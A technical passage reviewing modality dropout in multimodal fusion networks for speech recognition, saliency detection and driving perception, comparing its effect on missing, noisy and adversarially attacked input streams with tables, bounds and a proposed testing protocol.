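The tests remove video in six ways: whole clips at random, single frames at random, frames at a regular interval, or one continuous stretch at the start, middle or end. The pattern matters as much as the amount, because a network missing every second frame still receives video of part of each word, while a long gap hides whole words.

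The table shows word error rates at 0 dB for a conformer, a network that combines attention with convolution. This one concatenates the audio and video features of each frame.

| Training | All video | Every second frame missing | No video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 33.54 | 33.54 | 33.54 |
| Both streams, no dropping | 24.96 | 25.90 | 35.51 |
| Drops the whole video | 24.33 | 26.66 | 31.67 |
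| Drops the whole video or the whole soundtrack | 23.64 | 25.36 | 33.55 |
| Drops single frames | 27.58 | 27.56 | 32.54 |

When whole videos were dropped from half of the training examples, the network beat the sound-only recogniser by 1.9 points without video and lost no accuracy with all the video. *Conformers are All You Need for Visual Speech Recognition* (2023) reports a similar success for another recogniser that lost its video in half of the training examples. It met both conditions on five kinds of missing video, at a milder noise level.

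Dropping single frames worked less well. Chang and colleagues use $p$ for the probability of keeping a frame, so their best setting of 0.1 removes 90% of the frames. In a clip of 512 frames, the chance of losing all of them is about 4 in $10^{24}$. Keeping every frame is even less likely, which may be why this network did better with one frame in eight missing (26.51%) than with every frame present (27.58%).

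How well whole-video dropping works also depends on the network. In an LSTM, an older recurrent design, the error rate without video at 0 dB was 51.53% after ordinary training and 48.13% after training with dropping. The sound-only version had an error rate of 46.38%, so dropping removed about two thirds of the extra error relative to that version.

The result was much worse for a conformer that combines the streams by attention. These are its error rates with clean sound, where the sound-only version scored 17.34%:

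| Missing video | No dropping | Drops the whole video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.15 | 19.25 |
| Every second frame | 20.72 | 27.00 |
| Three quarters of the frames, at random | 23.56 | 47.17 |
| The middle three quarters | 24.90 | 50.91 |
| All | 98.33 | 20.14 |

Dropping the whole video from some training examples kept the network working when all the video was missing, but roughly doubled its errors when three quarters of the video was missing. Chang and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism handles blank frames poorly. The network had also been trained only on complete or entirely blank videos, never on partly blank ones. Testing only those two cases would not have revealed the increase in errors.

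Their own solution is a cascade, in which a sound-only network processes every frame and a second network on top adds the video. If a video frame is missing, the sound for that frame skips the second network. In training, each whole clip is randomly sent either through both networks or through the sound-only network alone. This was the only method that met both conditions for every network type and noise level they tried, but it requires information about which frames are missing. With all the video present at 0 dB, its error rate was 26.12%, compared with 24.33% for plain dropping.

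They also built a cascade by training the sound network first, then freezing it while they trained the upper network. Freezing guarantees that, without video, the system never does worse than the sound-only recogniser. The cascade met both conditions, but with all the video it scored 30.06%, about 5 percentage points worse than the network trained without any dropping.

The definition has a gap, because a network that ignores the video completely also meets it. Such a network's error rate equals the sound-only rate in every test, and both conditions allow equality. Attacks on the video could not affect this network, but it would be useless as a fusion network. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition only compares error rates with one another and does not measure how low they are.

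### When dropping makes the network ignore the video

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, found networks shifting toward reliance on one stream. They used the MISP recordings of groups chatting in Mandarin in rooms with a television on. The microphones and cameras are far from the speakers, the video is often blurred, and voices overlap in almost half of the test data. For the comparisons below, they left out test segments whose video already had gaps.

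Five recognisers were trained with drop rates from 0 to 0.7, and each was tested with between none and all of the video missing. Here the drop rate is the share of frames removed from a clip, not the chance of losing the whole stream. Higher rates gave fewer errors when most or all of the video was missing but more errors when little or none was. As the drop rate rose, the error rate varied less with the amount of missing video, moving closer to the constant error rate of a sound-only recogniser.

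That was their first piece of evidence that the network was learning to rely on sound alone. For the second, they compared the network's transcripts with the sound-only recogniser's output instead of the correct text. The higher the drop rate, the fewer characters differed. For the third, they fed complete clips to both recognisers and found that their internal features for the same clip became more alike as the drop rate rose.

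The third finding is hard to interpret because the fusion networks started from the weights of a trained sound-only recogniser. Dropping video during training may have kept them close to that recogniser instead of pulling them back towards it. Either way, they made less use of the video. The tests with complete video are the most convincing evidence, since any two recognisers will agree more when both receive only sound.

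Dai and colleagues explain the drift by dividing the information behind a decision into three parts: what only the sound provides, what only the video provides, and what both provide. They argue that dropping video increases the sound-only share and shrinks the other two, which they call the modality bias hypothesis. The hypothesis fits the results well, but they don't measure the three shares directly.

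A separate comparison gives exact character error rates. The columns show how much of the video was missing in the test.

| Training | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 |
| Both streams, no dropping | 21.14 | 23.77 | 25.57 | 25.87 | 26.65 |
| Every clip loses frames | 23.26 | 23.68 | 24.27 | 24.95 | 25.91 |
| Half of the clips lose frames | 21.72 | 22.56 | 23.37 | 24.46 | 25.64 |

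With complete video, the network trained without dropped frames had an error rate 3.99 points below the sound-only recogniser's. Dropping frames from every training clip cut that advantage to 1.87 points, less than half. Keeping half of the training clips complete preserved most of the advantage and gave better results at every level of missing video. No version matched the sound-only recogniser when all the video was missing.

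These results seem to contradict those of Chang and colleagues, whose best conformer lost no accuracy when the video was complete. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to recording quality, and say the drift is milder on clean sets such as LRS2 and LRS3, where dropping acts more like ordinary data augmentation. This is plausible, because relying on a blurred picture helps a network less in training if the picture is also missing half the time. But the two studies also differ in language, network, amount of training data and pattern of dropping, so recording quality may be only part of the explanation.

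The hypothesis also implies that dropping the dominant stream should have the opposite effect. Chang and colleagues' noisy test supports this, since the model that sometimes lost its sound in training had the lowest error rate with complete video, at 23.64%. On the MISP recordings, there was almost no benefit. Dropping either stream in training gave an error rate of 22.00% with complete video, compared with 22.08% for dropping video alone, and the error rate was 1.3 points higher than for dropping video alone when there was no video.

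### Keeping a teacher that saw the whole video

Dai and colleagues' remedy uses knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. It has four steps.

1. Train a fusion network on complete clips, and freeze a copy as the teacher.
2. Start the student, which has the same structure, from the teacher's weights.
3. Give the teacher the complete clip and the student the same clip with frames missing. Half of the student's clips stay complete.
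4. Train the student to transcribe the speech and to produce internal features like the teacher's.

The student's total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + 0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{speech}}.$$

The imitation loss compares features at two early points in the video branch. To match them, the student must use the neighbouring frames and the sound to estimate what the missing frames would have contributed. If it stopped processing the video, its features would no longer match and the loss would rise.

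The fair comparison is with a student that starts from the same weights and loses the same frames but has no teacher.

| Training | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the teacher | 21.53 | 22.47 | 23.65 | 24.55 | 25.90 |
| With the teacher | 21.11 | 21.77 | 22.78 | 24.02 | 25.45 |

The teacher lowered the student's error rate by 0.4 to 0.9 points at every level. With complete video, the student matched the 21.14% error rate of the network trained without dropping, so dropping no longer reduced accuracy.

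Without video, the student was still slightly worse than the sound-only recogniser. Dai and colleagues therefore added adapters, small sets of extra weights in the sound branch that the system switches on only when the video is completely missing. In that case, it also skips the video branch and the layers that merge the streams. These changes lowered the error rate to 24.94%, just under the sound-only recogniser's 25.13%, and cut computation by more than two thirds.

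Using the adapters is similar to switching to a separate sound-only recogniser. Their main advantage is their small size, since a version with only 4.5 MB of extra weights reached 25.08%. Like the cascade, they need a signal that the video is missing.

The whole system also beat the cascade on these recordings. Its error rate was 21.11% with complete video and 24.94% with no video, compared with 22.54% and 28.15% for the cascade. Without video, the cascade did 3 points worse than the sound-only recogniser, which a cascade should avoid. So a method that passed every test on YouTube video can still fail on other recordings.

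### Freezing the network that saw both streams

Hao, Zhong and Tang (2024), in *CoLA*, tackle the same cost in a different task. Their network marks the most noticeable object in a scene from a colour picture and a thermal or depth picture. Their method, conditional dropout, first trains the network on complete inputs and then freezes it. Next, it copies the encoders and trains only the copies, with one of the two pictures sometimes replaced by zeros. The features passed on to the rest of the network are

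$$g = F(x;\theta) + Z\big(F(x;\theta')\big),$$

where $x$ is the possibly incomplete input, $\theta$ are the frozen encoder weights and $\theta'$ the weights of the copy. $Z$ is a layer whose weights all start at zero. At first the copy therefore adds nothing, and the network behaves exactly as before. Training then gradually adds whatever helps with missing pictures.

The table shows F-measures on 2,500 pairs of colour and thermal pictures. The F-measure combines how much of the marked area is correct with how much of the object the network found, and higher is better.

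| Training | Both pictures | No colour | No thermal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 0.834 | 0.754 | 0.789 |
| Plain modality dropout | 0.805 | 0.759 | 0.795 |
| Conditional dropout | 0.843 | 0.774 | 0.822 |

Plain dropout lowered the score on complete inputs by 0.029 and barely raised the scores on incomplete ones. Conditional dropout improved all three scores. It was necessary both to freeze the original weights and to drop inputs while training the copy. When the original weights could change, the score on complete inputs fell to 0.822, and when the copy trained only on complete inputs, the score without colour was 0.743.

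However, most of the loss on complete inputs came from extra training. The plain-dropout network had trained for 60 more epochs than the original network. When Hao and colleagues gave the original the same extra training without dropping any pictures, its score fell to 0.810. Dropping therefore accounts for only 0.005 of the 0.029 lost. On two smaller test sets, it accounts for about a third of the loss. A builder who adds dropping to a finished network would need this control to tell how much of any loss comes from dropping.

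Conditional dropout is meant to preserve performance when both inputs are present, while the two-step cascade preserves accuracy on sound alone. The cascade does this by freezing a network trained only on sound, and as a result it learns to use the video less well. Hao and colleagues instead freeze a network that already uses both inputs. The copy still contributes when both pictures are present, so the earlier performance isn't guaranteed, but it held in their tests.

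### Detecting over-reliance

A small drop when a stream is removed can't by itself distinguish a network that copes well from one that never used the stream. Comparing its scores with and without the stream to those of a single-stream network separates the two. For error rates $E$ in speech,

$$E_{\text{no video}} - E_{\text{complete}} = \big(E_{\text{sound only}} - E_{\text{complete}}\big) + \big(E_{\text{no video}} - E_{\text{sound only}}\big).$$

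The first bracket is the value of the video, or how much better the fusion network does than a recogniser trained on sound alone, and should be large. The second is the avoidable loss, and should be zero or negative. The table gives both for the results above, in percentage points.

| Recordings | Training | Rise when video is removed | Value of the video | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 0 dB | No dropping | 10.55 | 8.58 | 1.97 |
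| | Drops the whole video | 7.34 | 9.21 | −1.87 |
| | Two-step cascade | 3.48 | 3.48 | 0.00 |
| MISP | No dropping | 5.51 | 3.99 | 1.52 |
| | Every clip loses frames | 2.65 | 1.87 | 0.78 |
| | Teacher and adapters | 3.83 | 4.02 | −0.19 |

On the YouTube recordings, the two-step cascade has the smallest rise and so looks the most robust, but it also benefits least from the video. Dropping whole videos during training also made the rise smaller, but it increased the benefit from the video. Among the MISP networks, the one trained with frames missing from every clip has the smallest rise because it uses the video least.

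Another check is to damage the dominant stream and leave the weaker one intact. Dai and colleagues added babble noise absent from the networks' training data to recordings from head-worn microphones, and left the video unchanged. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −5 dB, the noise has about three times the power of the speech. The table gives character error rates.

| Training | No added noise | 0 dB | −2.5 dB | −5 dB |
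|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 18.10 | 33.52 | 62.17 | 75.76 |
| Every clip loses frames | 17.71 | 29.40 | 51.63 | 63.80 |
| Teacher and adapters | 16.86 | 26.67 | 44.97 | 55.65 |

Without added noise, the two fusion networks differ by less than a point, so the over-reliance is easy to miss. At −5 dB, they differ by more than 8 points. The weaker one still beats the sound-only recogniser by 12 points, so it was still making some use of the video. Part of its deficit may also come from never training on complete clips, whereas the teacher's student trained on them half the time.

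Dai and colleagues don't report this test for the network trained without dropping. That result would show how much of the video's value the remedy preserved. A builder should test that network too, along with a lip-reading network trained on video alone. As noise drowns out the speech, the fusion network's error rate should level off near the lip-reading network's. If it rises well above that, the fusion network is still relying on audio that no longer contains the words.

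## From absence to noise to attack: why tolerating one fault does not ensure tolerance of the next

A network trained with modality dropout often keeps working when a stream disappears, but this does not ensure that it will withstand an attack on that stream. A stream carrying wrong data can do more harm than a missing one, and dropout training does not limit that harm.

### The case for carry-over

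Suppose a network gives each class a score. Its lead is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so the network is right as long as the lead is positive. In the simplest kind of fusion, the lead is a sum $r + s(x)$, where $s(x)$ is the contribution of one stream with input $x$ and $r$ is the combined contribution of all the others.

Dropping streams at random penalises a network for drawing its lead from only one of them, as in the squared-loss model. If three streams each supply a third of the lead, an attacker who makes one useless leaves two thirds. Without dropping, one stream might supply nearly all of the lead, and the attacker would only have to spoil that one. Dropout training removes this weak point, which is a good reason to expect some protection.

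How much protection it gives depends on what the attacker can do beyond making the stream useless. An absent stream contributes roughly nothing, so the network survives its loss if $r > 0$. To survive every attack of size $\epsilon$, it needs

$$r + \min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} s(x+\delta) > 0.$$

Dropout trains the network to meet the first condition. The second also requires a lower bound on $s$, which an even split on real data does not provide. A stream that normally adds 1 to the lead might subtract 10 after an attack.

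If each of three streams had one vote and the majority won, two clean streams that agreed on the right class would always beat an attacked third. But fusion networks usually add or average scores, which have no natural limit, so one stream can outweigh the other two. Yang and colleagues found that an attacked stream usually outweighed two clean ones, even when the network simply averaged the outputs of three single-stream networks.

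### A theorem about random fading

The best theoretical support for carry-over comes from *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2020), which studies ordinary dropout in generalised linear models. It describes training as a game between a statistician, who chooses the model's weights, and an opponent called nature, which damages the data by multiplying each input value by a random factor.

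Nature can choose the distribution of each factor. If $q$ is the drop probability, every factor must lie between 0 and $1/(1-q)$ and average 1, and the factors must be independent of one another and of the data. Blanchet and colleagues prove that the most damaging choice is dropout itself, where each factor is 0 with probability $q$ and $1/(1-q)$ otherwise. Weights that minimise the dropout loss therefore also minimise the highest average loss nature can cause.

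The proof relies on the loss for any one example being a convex function of the prediction, which means that its curve never bends downwards. Moving a factor's probability out to the ends of its permitted range, while keeping the factor's average at 1, therefore cannot lower the expected loss. Dropout puts all the probability at the two ends.

The theorem concerns single input values, but the same argument works with one factor per stream, because the prediction is still a sum of terms with independent factors. For these models, modality dropout with rescaling is therefore the best training against a stream that randomly fades or strengthens within the permitted range. At a drop probability of 10%, that range runs from complete loss to 1.11 times normal strength.

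Unlike nature, an attacker can add to a value instead of scaling it, and the changes need not average out. Most importantly, an attacker chooses the actual changes, while nature chooses only the odds for each factor, so the attacker can match each change to the weight applied to it. The theorem also limits only the average loss, so the error on a particular input can still be large.

### Two good answers with nothing fixed between them

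Dropping streams during training does not even guarantee that a deep network will rely equally on each one. A detector could, for example, use only the camera when its lidar input is all zeros and only the lidar otherwise. Such a detector copes as well as possible with a missing lidar, and a missing camera makes no difference while the lidar works. If lidar alone is enough to find the objects in the training data, the detector's loss under dropout will also be low.

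Yet in this detector the camera has no influence whenever the lidar is sending data, so an attacker who alters the lidar only has to fool a single-sensor detector. A linear model can't switch like this because it uses the same weights whether or not a stream is present, which is why the squared-loss model tended towards an even split. A deep network can switch, and some of the remedies in earlier sections build in a switch deliberately, such as the adapters that Dai and colleagues turn on only when the video is missing. Ordinary dropout training probably leads to something between a complete switch and an even split.

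Dropout trains the network on each example's real reading and on the fill value that replaces it when the stream is dropped. An attacked reading is usually very close to the real reading and far from the fill value, so the network processes it as data from a working sensor and gives it the usual weight. A presence flag does not help, because the stream is present. Training teaches the network the correct output at the real reading but does not limit how quickly the output changes nearby.

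### An illustration with 10,000 small weights

A linear example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. One stream has 10,000 independent input values $x_i$, each with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.2$. The stream contributes $s = \sum_i w_i x_i$ to the lead, and every weight $w_i$ is 0.001 or −0.001.

The square root of the weights' summed squares, $\|w\|_2$, is 0.1, and the sum of their absolute values, $\|w\|_1$, is 10. The table compares three changes to the stream, using an attack size of 8/255, or about 0.031.

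| Change | Movement of the lead | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The stream is replaced by zeros | Typically $\sigma\|w\|_2$ | 0.02 |
| Each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random | Typically $\epsilon\|w\|_2$ | 0.003 |
| Each value moves by 8/255 in the worst direction | $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ | 0.31 |

Suppose the other streams supply a lead of 0.2. Losing this stream then has little effect, as does the random noise, but the attack reverses the decision even though it changes each value by less than a sixth of that value's normal spread.

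Removal does little because the contributions of the real values mostly cancel. About half are positive and half negative, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number. Random noise cancels in the same way. The attacker matches the sign of every change to the sign of its weight, so all 10,000 changes push the lead in the same direction. With weights of equal size, the attack is $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ times as effective as random changes of the same size.

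This is also one reason streams with many values are easy to attack. Yu and colleagues, who found a fusion network as vulnerable as a single-stream one, cite earlier evidence that networks with more input dimensions are less robust. In the example, the attack moves the lead further than removal does once the stream has more than about 41 values, and a single camera picture has far more.

Modality dropout penalises the square of the stream's contribution on real data. At a keep probability of 0.9, the average penalty here is $0.09 \times 0.02^2$, or 0.000036, which is so small that it barely changes the weights. The damage from an attack depends on $\|w\|_1$, which does not appear in the penalty.

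Training with random noise of size 8/255 adds a penalty of $\epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$, or about 0.00001. This penalty encourages smaller weights, which also limit the attack. But the squared movement from the worst-case change is 10,000 times larger than the penalty. Random noise would have to be about 3.1 per value, more than 15 times the normal spread of the data, to move the lead as far as the attack does.

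Even an attacker who can only delete values can do far more harm than the loss of the whole stream, by choosing which values to delete. If the values follow a bell curve, deleting only those that support the correct class lowers its lead by about 0.8, 40 times the typical effect of deleting all of them. Training with whole streams dropped does not expose the network to this selective deletion.

The example assumes that the values are independent. If all 10,000 rose and fell together and all the weights had the same sign, removing the stream would typically move the lead by 2, while the attack would still move it by only 0.31, so tolerating absence would be the harder test. Real pictures lie between these extremes, since neighbouring pixels are similar but fine detail varies.

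Relative to removing a stream, the attack does the most damage through patterns that rarely occur in real data. The dropout penalty depends only on contributions measured on real data, so a pattern of changes that almost never appears there adds almost nothing to the penalty, however strongly the network responds to it.

### Training for noise in one source

Noise training seems closer to an attack than dropping does, because the stream stays present but becomes wrong. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, studied it for networks in which one source is noisy and the others are clean. They begin with a linear model of two sources:

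$$y = \beta_1^\top z_1 + \beta_2^\top z_2 + \beta_3^\top z_3.$$

Only source 1 contains the information $z_1$, only source 2 contains $z_2$, and both contain $z_3$. The vectors $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ give the correct weights. For a camera and a lidar, $z_1$ might be colour, $z_2$ depth, and $z_3$ what both sensors reveal about whether an object is present.

A fusion model can take $z_3$ from either source. If it gives the two copies weights $g_1$ and $g_2$, its prediction is perfect on clean data whenever $g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$, so we can't tell from clean accuracy how the model divides the shared information. A model that takes nearly all of it from source 2 will tolerate noise in source 1 but fail badly when source 2 is noisy.

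Kim and Ghosh propose a loss that targets the worst case among the sources. It adds noise $\epsilon_i$ to one source at a time and keeps the largest resulting loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAXSSN}} = \max_i\; \mathcal{L}\big(y,\, f(x_i+\epsilon_i,\; x_{-i})\big).$$

If the noise in every value is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2(\|\beta_1\|_2^2+\|g_1\|_2^2)$ when source 1 is noisy and $\sigma^2(\|\beta_2\|_2^2+\|g_2\|_2^2)$ when source 2 is. The best split makes these two errors equal if it can. Write $B_i$ for the squared length of $\beta_i$, and let the model take a share $t$ of the shared information from source 1, so that $g_1 = t\beta_3$ and $g_2 = (1-t)\beta_3$. The errors are equal when

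$$t = \frac12 + \frac{B_2-B_1}{2B_3}.$$

The paper's main text gives $g_1$ as $t$, but the proof in its appendix also includes $\beta_3$. If one source's private information matters so much that no split can equalise the errors, the model should take all the shared information from the other source.

For example, let the squared lengths of $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ be 1, 3 and 4. The best model takes three quarters of the shared information from source 1 and a quarter from source 2. In units of $\sigma^2$, its error is $1 + 0.75^2\times4 = 3.25$ with noise in source 1 and $3 + 0.25^2\times4 = 3.25$ with noise in source 2. Training with noise in both sources at once splits the shared information evenly instead, which raises the error with noise in source 2 to 4.

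Noise in source 2 will produce an error of at least 3 under any split, because only source 2 contains the private information $z_2$, and a model that is perfect on clean data has to use it.

In a deep network, nobody knows in advance which features are shared, so Kim and Ghosh train the whole network and alternate clean and noisy steps. They compare three versions of the noisy step:

- **Worst source.** The network processes one noisy version of the batch for each source, and the update uses only the version with the highest loss. They call this TrainSSN.
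- **Alternating sources.** Each noisy step damages the next source in turn, which avoids the extra passes through the network. This is TrainSSNAlt.
- **All sources.** Every source is noisy at once, as in standard noise training. This is TrainASN.

They also change the layer that merges the features. The usual layer in their detector averages the two sources channel by channel, so the tenth camera channel can mix only with the tenth lidar channel, even if the two represent different things. Their latent ensemble layer instead learns which channels to combine. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights pushes each output channel to use only a few inputs, so features from a single source can pass through the merge.

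### Results on KITTI

Kim and Ghosh tested these methods with AVOD, a 3D detector that uses a camera and a lidar, on cars in the KITTI driving dataset. They trained on 3,712 frames and tested on 3,769. The table gives average precision for cars of moderate difficulty. One score was measured with a noisy camera and the other with a noisy lidar. The third column shows the lower of the two scores, and the last column shows the gap between them.

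| Fusion layer and training | Clean | Lower noisy score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, clean data only | 72.74 | 41.84 | 22.42 |
| Average, noise in all sources | 66.68 | 52.72 | 12.72 |
| Average, worst source | 67.10 | 62.14 | 3.42 |
| Average, alternating sources | 67.61 | 57.61 | 8.73 |
| Latent ensemble, clean data only | 67.69 | 53.95 | 0.98 |
| Latent ensemble, noise in all sources | 64.75 | 58.25 | 0.85 |
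| Latent ensemble, worst source | 65.00 | 60.39 | 2.51 |
| Latent ensemble, alternating sources | 66.42 | 55.48 | 7.88 |

With the averaging layer, training on the worst source raised the lower noisy score by 20 points and made the two sources almost equally reliable. The new layer added 12 points without noise training. But the two gains were not additive, since the averaging layer with worst-source training beat every version of the new layer.

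The method also lowered scores on clean data more than Kim and Ghosh suggest. The only decrease they report is a small one in the version of the task that locates cars from above, but that score fell by 6.9 points for cars of moderate difficulty, and the corresponding 3D score fell by 5.6 points. Scores for easy and hard cars fell by less than half a point.

The advantage of targeting one source also depends on the network. When features were merged by concatenation and only the layers after the encoders were trained, worst-source training scored 55.1 on moderate cars, against 54.5 for training with noise in all sources. On easy cars it scored lower, 64.4 against 68.2. The linear analysis assumes concatenation, yet its prediction failed in the network design closest to that assumption.

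These networks learned to handle a very visible fault. The camera noise had a standard deviation of 191 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 24 times an attack size of 8, and it hid so much of the picture that the test is close to removing the camera. In another experiment, the researchers deleted three quarters of either the image rows or the lidar's laser beams. The lower of the two resulting scores was again highest with worst-source training, at 57.9 against 51.7 without it. The researchers trained separate networks for this fault, so the results don't show whether learning to cope with noise also helps with deleted rows or beams.

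### What changes when the noise becomes an attack

Kim and Ghosh discuss attacks only in theory, in their supplement. They use a linear classifier with the same private and shared information, and attack it by moving every value of one source by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction. The attack lowers the score of the correct class by

$$\epsilon\big(\|\beta_1\|_1+\|g_1\|_1\big) \quad\text{or}\quad \epsilon\big(\|\beta_2\|_1+\|g_2\|_1\big),$$

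depending on the source. The structure is the same as for noise, except that sums of absolute weights have replaced sums of squares.

One weight of 0.1 and 10,000 weights of 0.001 both have a sum of squares of 0.01, so random noise has the same effect through either set. Their absolute sums are 0.1 and 10, so the attack moves the output 100 times as far through the second set. A model that divides its weights perfectly between two sources to resist noise can therefore leave one source much more exposed to attack than the other.

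The supplement's derivation doesn't support its conclusion about attacks. Kim and Ghosh write that training against attacks on all sources at once protects just as well against an attack on one, provided neither source's private weights outweigh the other's by more than the shared weights. Suppose the absolute sums of $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are 1, 3 and 4. The best split gives source 1 shared weights totaling 3 and source 2 shared weights totaling 1, so an attack on either source lowers the score by $4\epsilon$.

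An attack on both sources lowers the score by $8\epsilon$ under this split and also when source 2 supplies all the shared information. In the second case, an attack on source 2 alone lowers the score by $7\epsilon$. Training against the joint attack does not favor either split, so it can find the best split only by chance.

Yang and colleagues later tested a version of the latent ensemble layer under attack, but they trained it on attacked streams. Their test therefore doesn't show how much protection training on noise alone would give.

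### How large an attack has to be

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, give a formula for an attack size that a fusion network is certain to withstand. It applies to a classifier with a separate encoder for each stream and a linear layer that combines their features. For the correct class $y$ and a rival class $j$, they write the lead as

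$$h_y-h_j = c_1\zeta_1(x_1)+c_2\zeta_2(x_2)+b.$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $c_m$ is the weight of stream $m$ in the decision. The linear layer has one set of weights per class, and $c_m$ is the length of the difference between the sets for $y$ and $j$.
- $\zeta_m$ is the stream's margin, the distance of its features from the boundary between the two classes. It is negative if they favour the rival.
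- $b$ is a constant difference between the classes that does not depend on the input.
- $\tau_m$ is the stream's sensitivity, or Lipschitz constant. If the input changes by a total length $d$, the margin changes by at most $\tau_m d$.

An attack on stream 1 cannot change the decision between these classes unless its total length is at least

$$\frac{c_1\zeta_1(x_1)+c_2\zeta_2(x_2)+b}{c_1\tau_1}.$$

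To reach the decision boundary, the attacker must reduce the lead to zero. Stream 2 and the constant stay the same, so the whole reduction must come from $c_1\zeta_1$. A change of length $d$ can reduce this term by at most $c_1\tau_1 d$, so $c_1\tau_1 d$ must be at least as large as the original lead. Dividing by $c_1\tau_1$ gives the bound.

The 10,000-weight example agrees with the formula. Its lead is about 0.2 and $c_1\tau_1 = \|w\|_2 = 0.1$, so the attack must have a Euclidean length of about 2. Spread evenly over 10,000 values, that is about 0.02 per value, or 5/255, so an attack of 8/255 is large enough.

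In a deep network, an attack usually has to be larger than the bound to succeed. The bound is based on sensitivity, which measures the network's steepest response, and the attacker may not find a path that steep all the way to the decision boundary. A small bound therefore doesn't prove that a small attack will work. With more than two classes, the bound has to be calculated for every rival class, because the one with the second-highest score is not always the easiest to reach.

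The formula also assumes that the streams meet only in the last layer. If they mix earlier, as in many driving and speech networks, an attack on stream 1 can also change the features in stream 2's branch. Yang, Wei and colleagues extend the analysis to this case by adding a term for that second path to the denominator.

### Which terms dropout improves

Dropping stream 1 during training forces the network to classify from stream 2 alone, which should increase $\zeta_2$. It may also shift some of the weight from $c_1$ to $c_2$. Both changes raise the bound for an attack on stream 1 if everything else stays the same, so this part of the argument for carry-over still holds.

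But dropout does not directly limit the sensitivity $\tau_1$. The invented numbers below show what can happen if $b=0$ and an absent stream contributes nothing.

| Network | $c_1$ | $\zeta_1$ | $\tau_1$ | $c_2$ | $\zeta_2$ | Lead with both | Lead without stream 1 | Bound for stream 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on stream 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Balanced | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
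| Balanced but more sensitive | 1.5 | 2 | 8 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 |

The first network can only guess between the two classes when stream 1 is missing. The second and third handle its absence equally well, and no test with complete or missing inputs would tell them apart on this example. However, the third network's bound is half the second's and lower than that of the original over-reliant network.

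A larger margin can be misleading for a similar reason. If training doubles all of an encoder's features, it doubles both the margin and the sensitivity. The stream then looks twice as reliable, but an attacker can also move its score twice as far. Robustness to attack depends on the margin relative to the sensitivity, but the usual losses reward higher scores regardless of how the network achieves them.

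The bound also explains why attacks on different streams of the same network can differ greatly in strength. The numerator is the same for every stream, so the bound varies only with $c_m\tau_m$, which Yang, Wei and colleagues call the vulnerability indicator. A network that relies more on one stream gives it a large $c_m$. If that stream is also sensitive, it is the obvious one to attack, as they found for sound in a network that recognises actions from sound and video.

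They therefore train for the bound more directly. Their method first enlarges the smaller of the two margins during ordinary training. It then freezes the encoders and adjusts each stream's weight for each class to raise the bound. To keep these steps from interfering, they require the weight vectors in each stream's classifier to have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. Unlike dropout, the second step accounts for sensitivity, but because the encoders are frozen, it can only reduce a sensitive stream's influence.

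### A network that ignores the stream

The bound for stream 1 grows without limit as $c_1$ approaches zero, which matches the earlier point that an attacker gains nothing from a stream the network ignores. Dropping a stream too often can push a network toward ignoring it, as Dai and colleagues found with blurred video, and the network then loses the information in that stream.

Ignoring a stream also makes the others easier to attack. If stream 2 of the balanced network in the table has a sensitivity of 2, the bound for an attack on it is $4.5/(1.5\times2) = 1.5$. If the network stops using stream 1 and nothing else changes, the lead falls from 4.5 to 1.5 and the bound for stream 2 falls to 0.5. An attack a third as large may now be enough, because no clean stream remains to support the right answer.

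Strong results against attacks on one stream therefore need the check used earlier for speech. If the fusion network is no more accurate on clean inputs than a network trained without that stream, it may resist the attack only because it doesn't use the stream.

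## Testing a trained network against attack on one stream

Testing whether modality dropout protects a network from attack requires attacking two networks that differ only in whether streams were dropped during training. The closest experiments, which pair sound with video, camera with lidar, and camera with radar, each omit part of this comparison, and perhaps nobody has published it in full.

### The test in order

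1. Train a twin with the same structure, data, starting weights and number of training steps, but without dropping. Repeat both with several random seeds, and train one network on each stream alone.
2. Score both networks on complete inputs.
3. Remove each stream in turn, using the fill value that the deployed software will use.
4. Add random noise to each stream in turn, at the same sizes as the attacks.
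5. Attack each stream in turn with PGD, at sizes from barely noticeable up to one that could replace the stream entirely.
6. Compare the two networks at every size. For each network, also compare accuracy under attack with accuracy when the same stream is absent.

Pretraining is easy to overlook when matching the twins. Yang, Wei and colleagues trained a network with three input streams to recognise actions in UCF101, a set of videos showing 101 kinds of action. Starting from encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs raised its accuracy on complete inputs from 56.4% to 85.1%, but lowered its accuracy under a PGD attack on all the streams from 43.1% to 26.2%. If only one of the twins had pretrained encoders, a builder could mistake the effect of pretraining for an effect of dropping streams in training.

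Write $A$ for accuracy. The gain from dropping when a stream is absent, and the gain under an attack of size $\epsilon$ on the same stream, are

$$G_{\text{absent}} = A^{\text{drop}}_{\text{absent}} - A^{\text{twin}}_{\text{absent}}, \qquad G_{\epsilon} = A^{\text{drop}}_{\epsilon} - A^{\text{twin}}_{\epsilon}.$$

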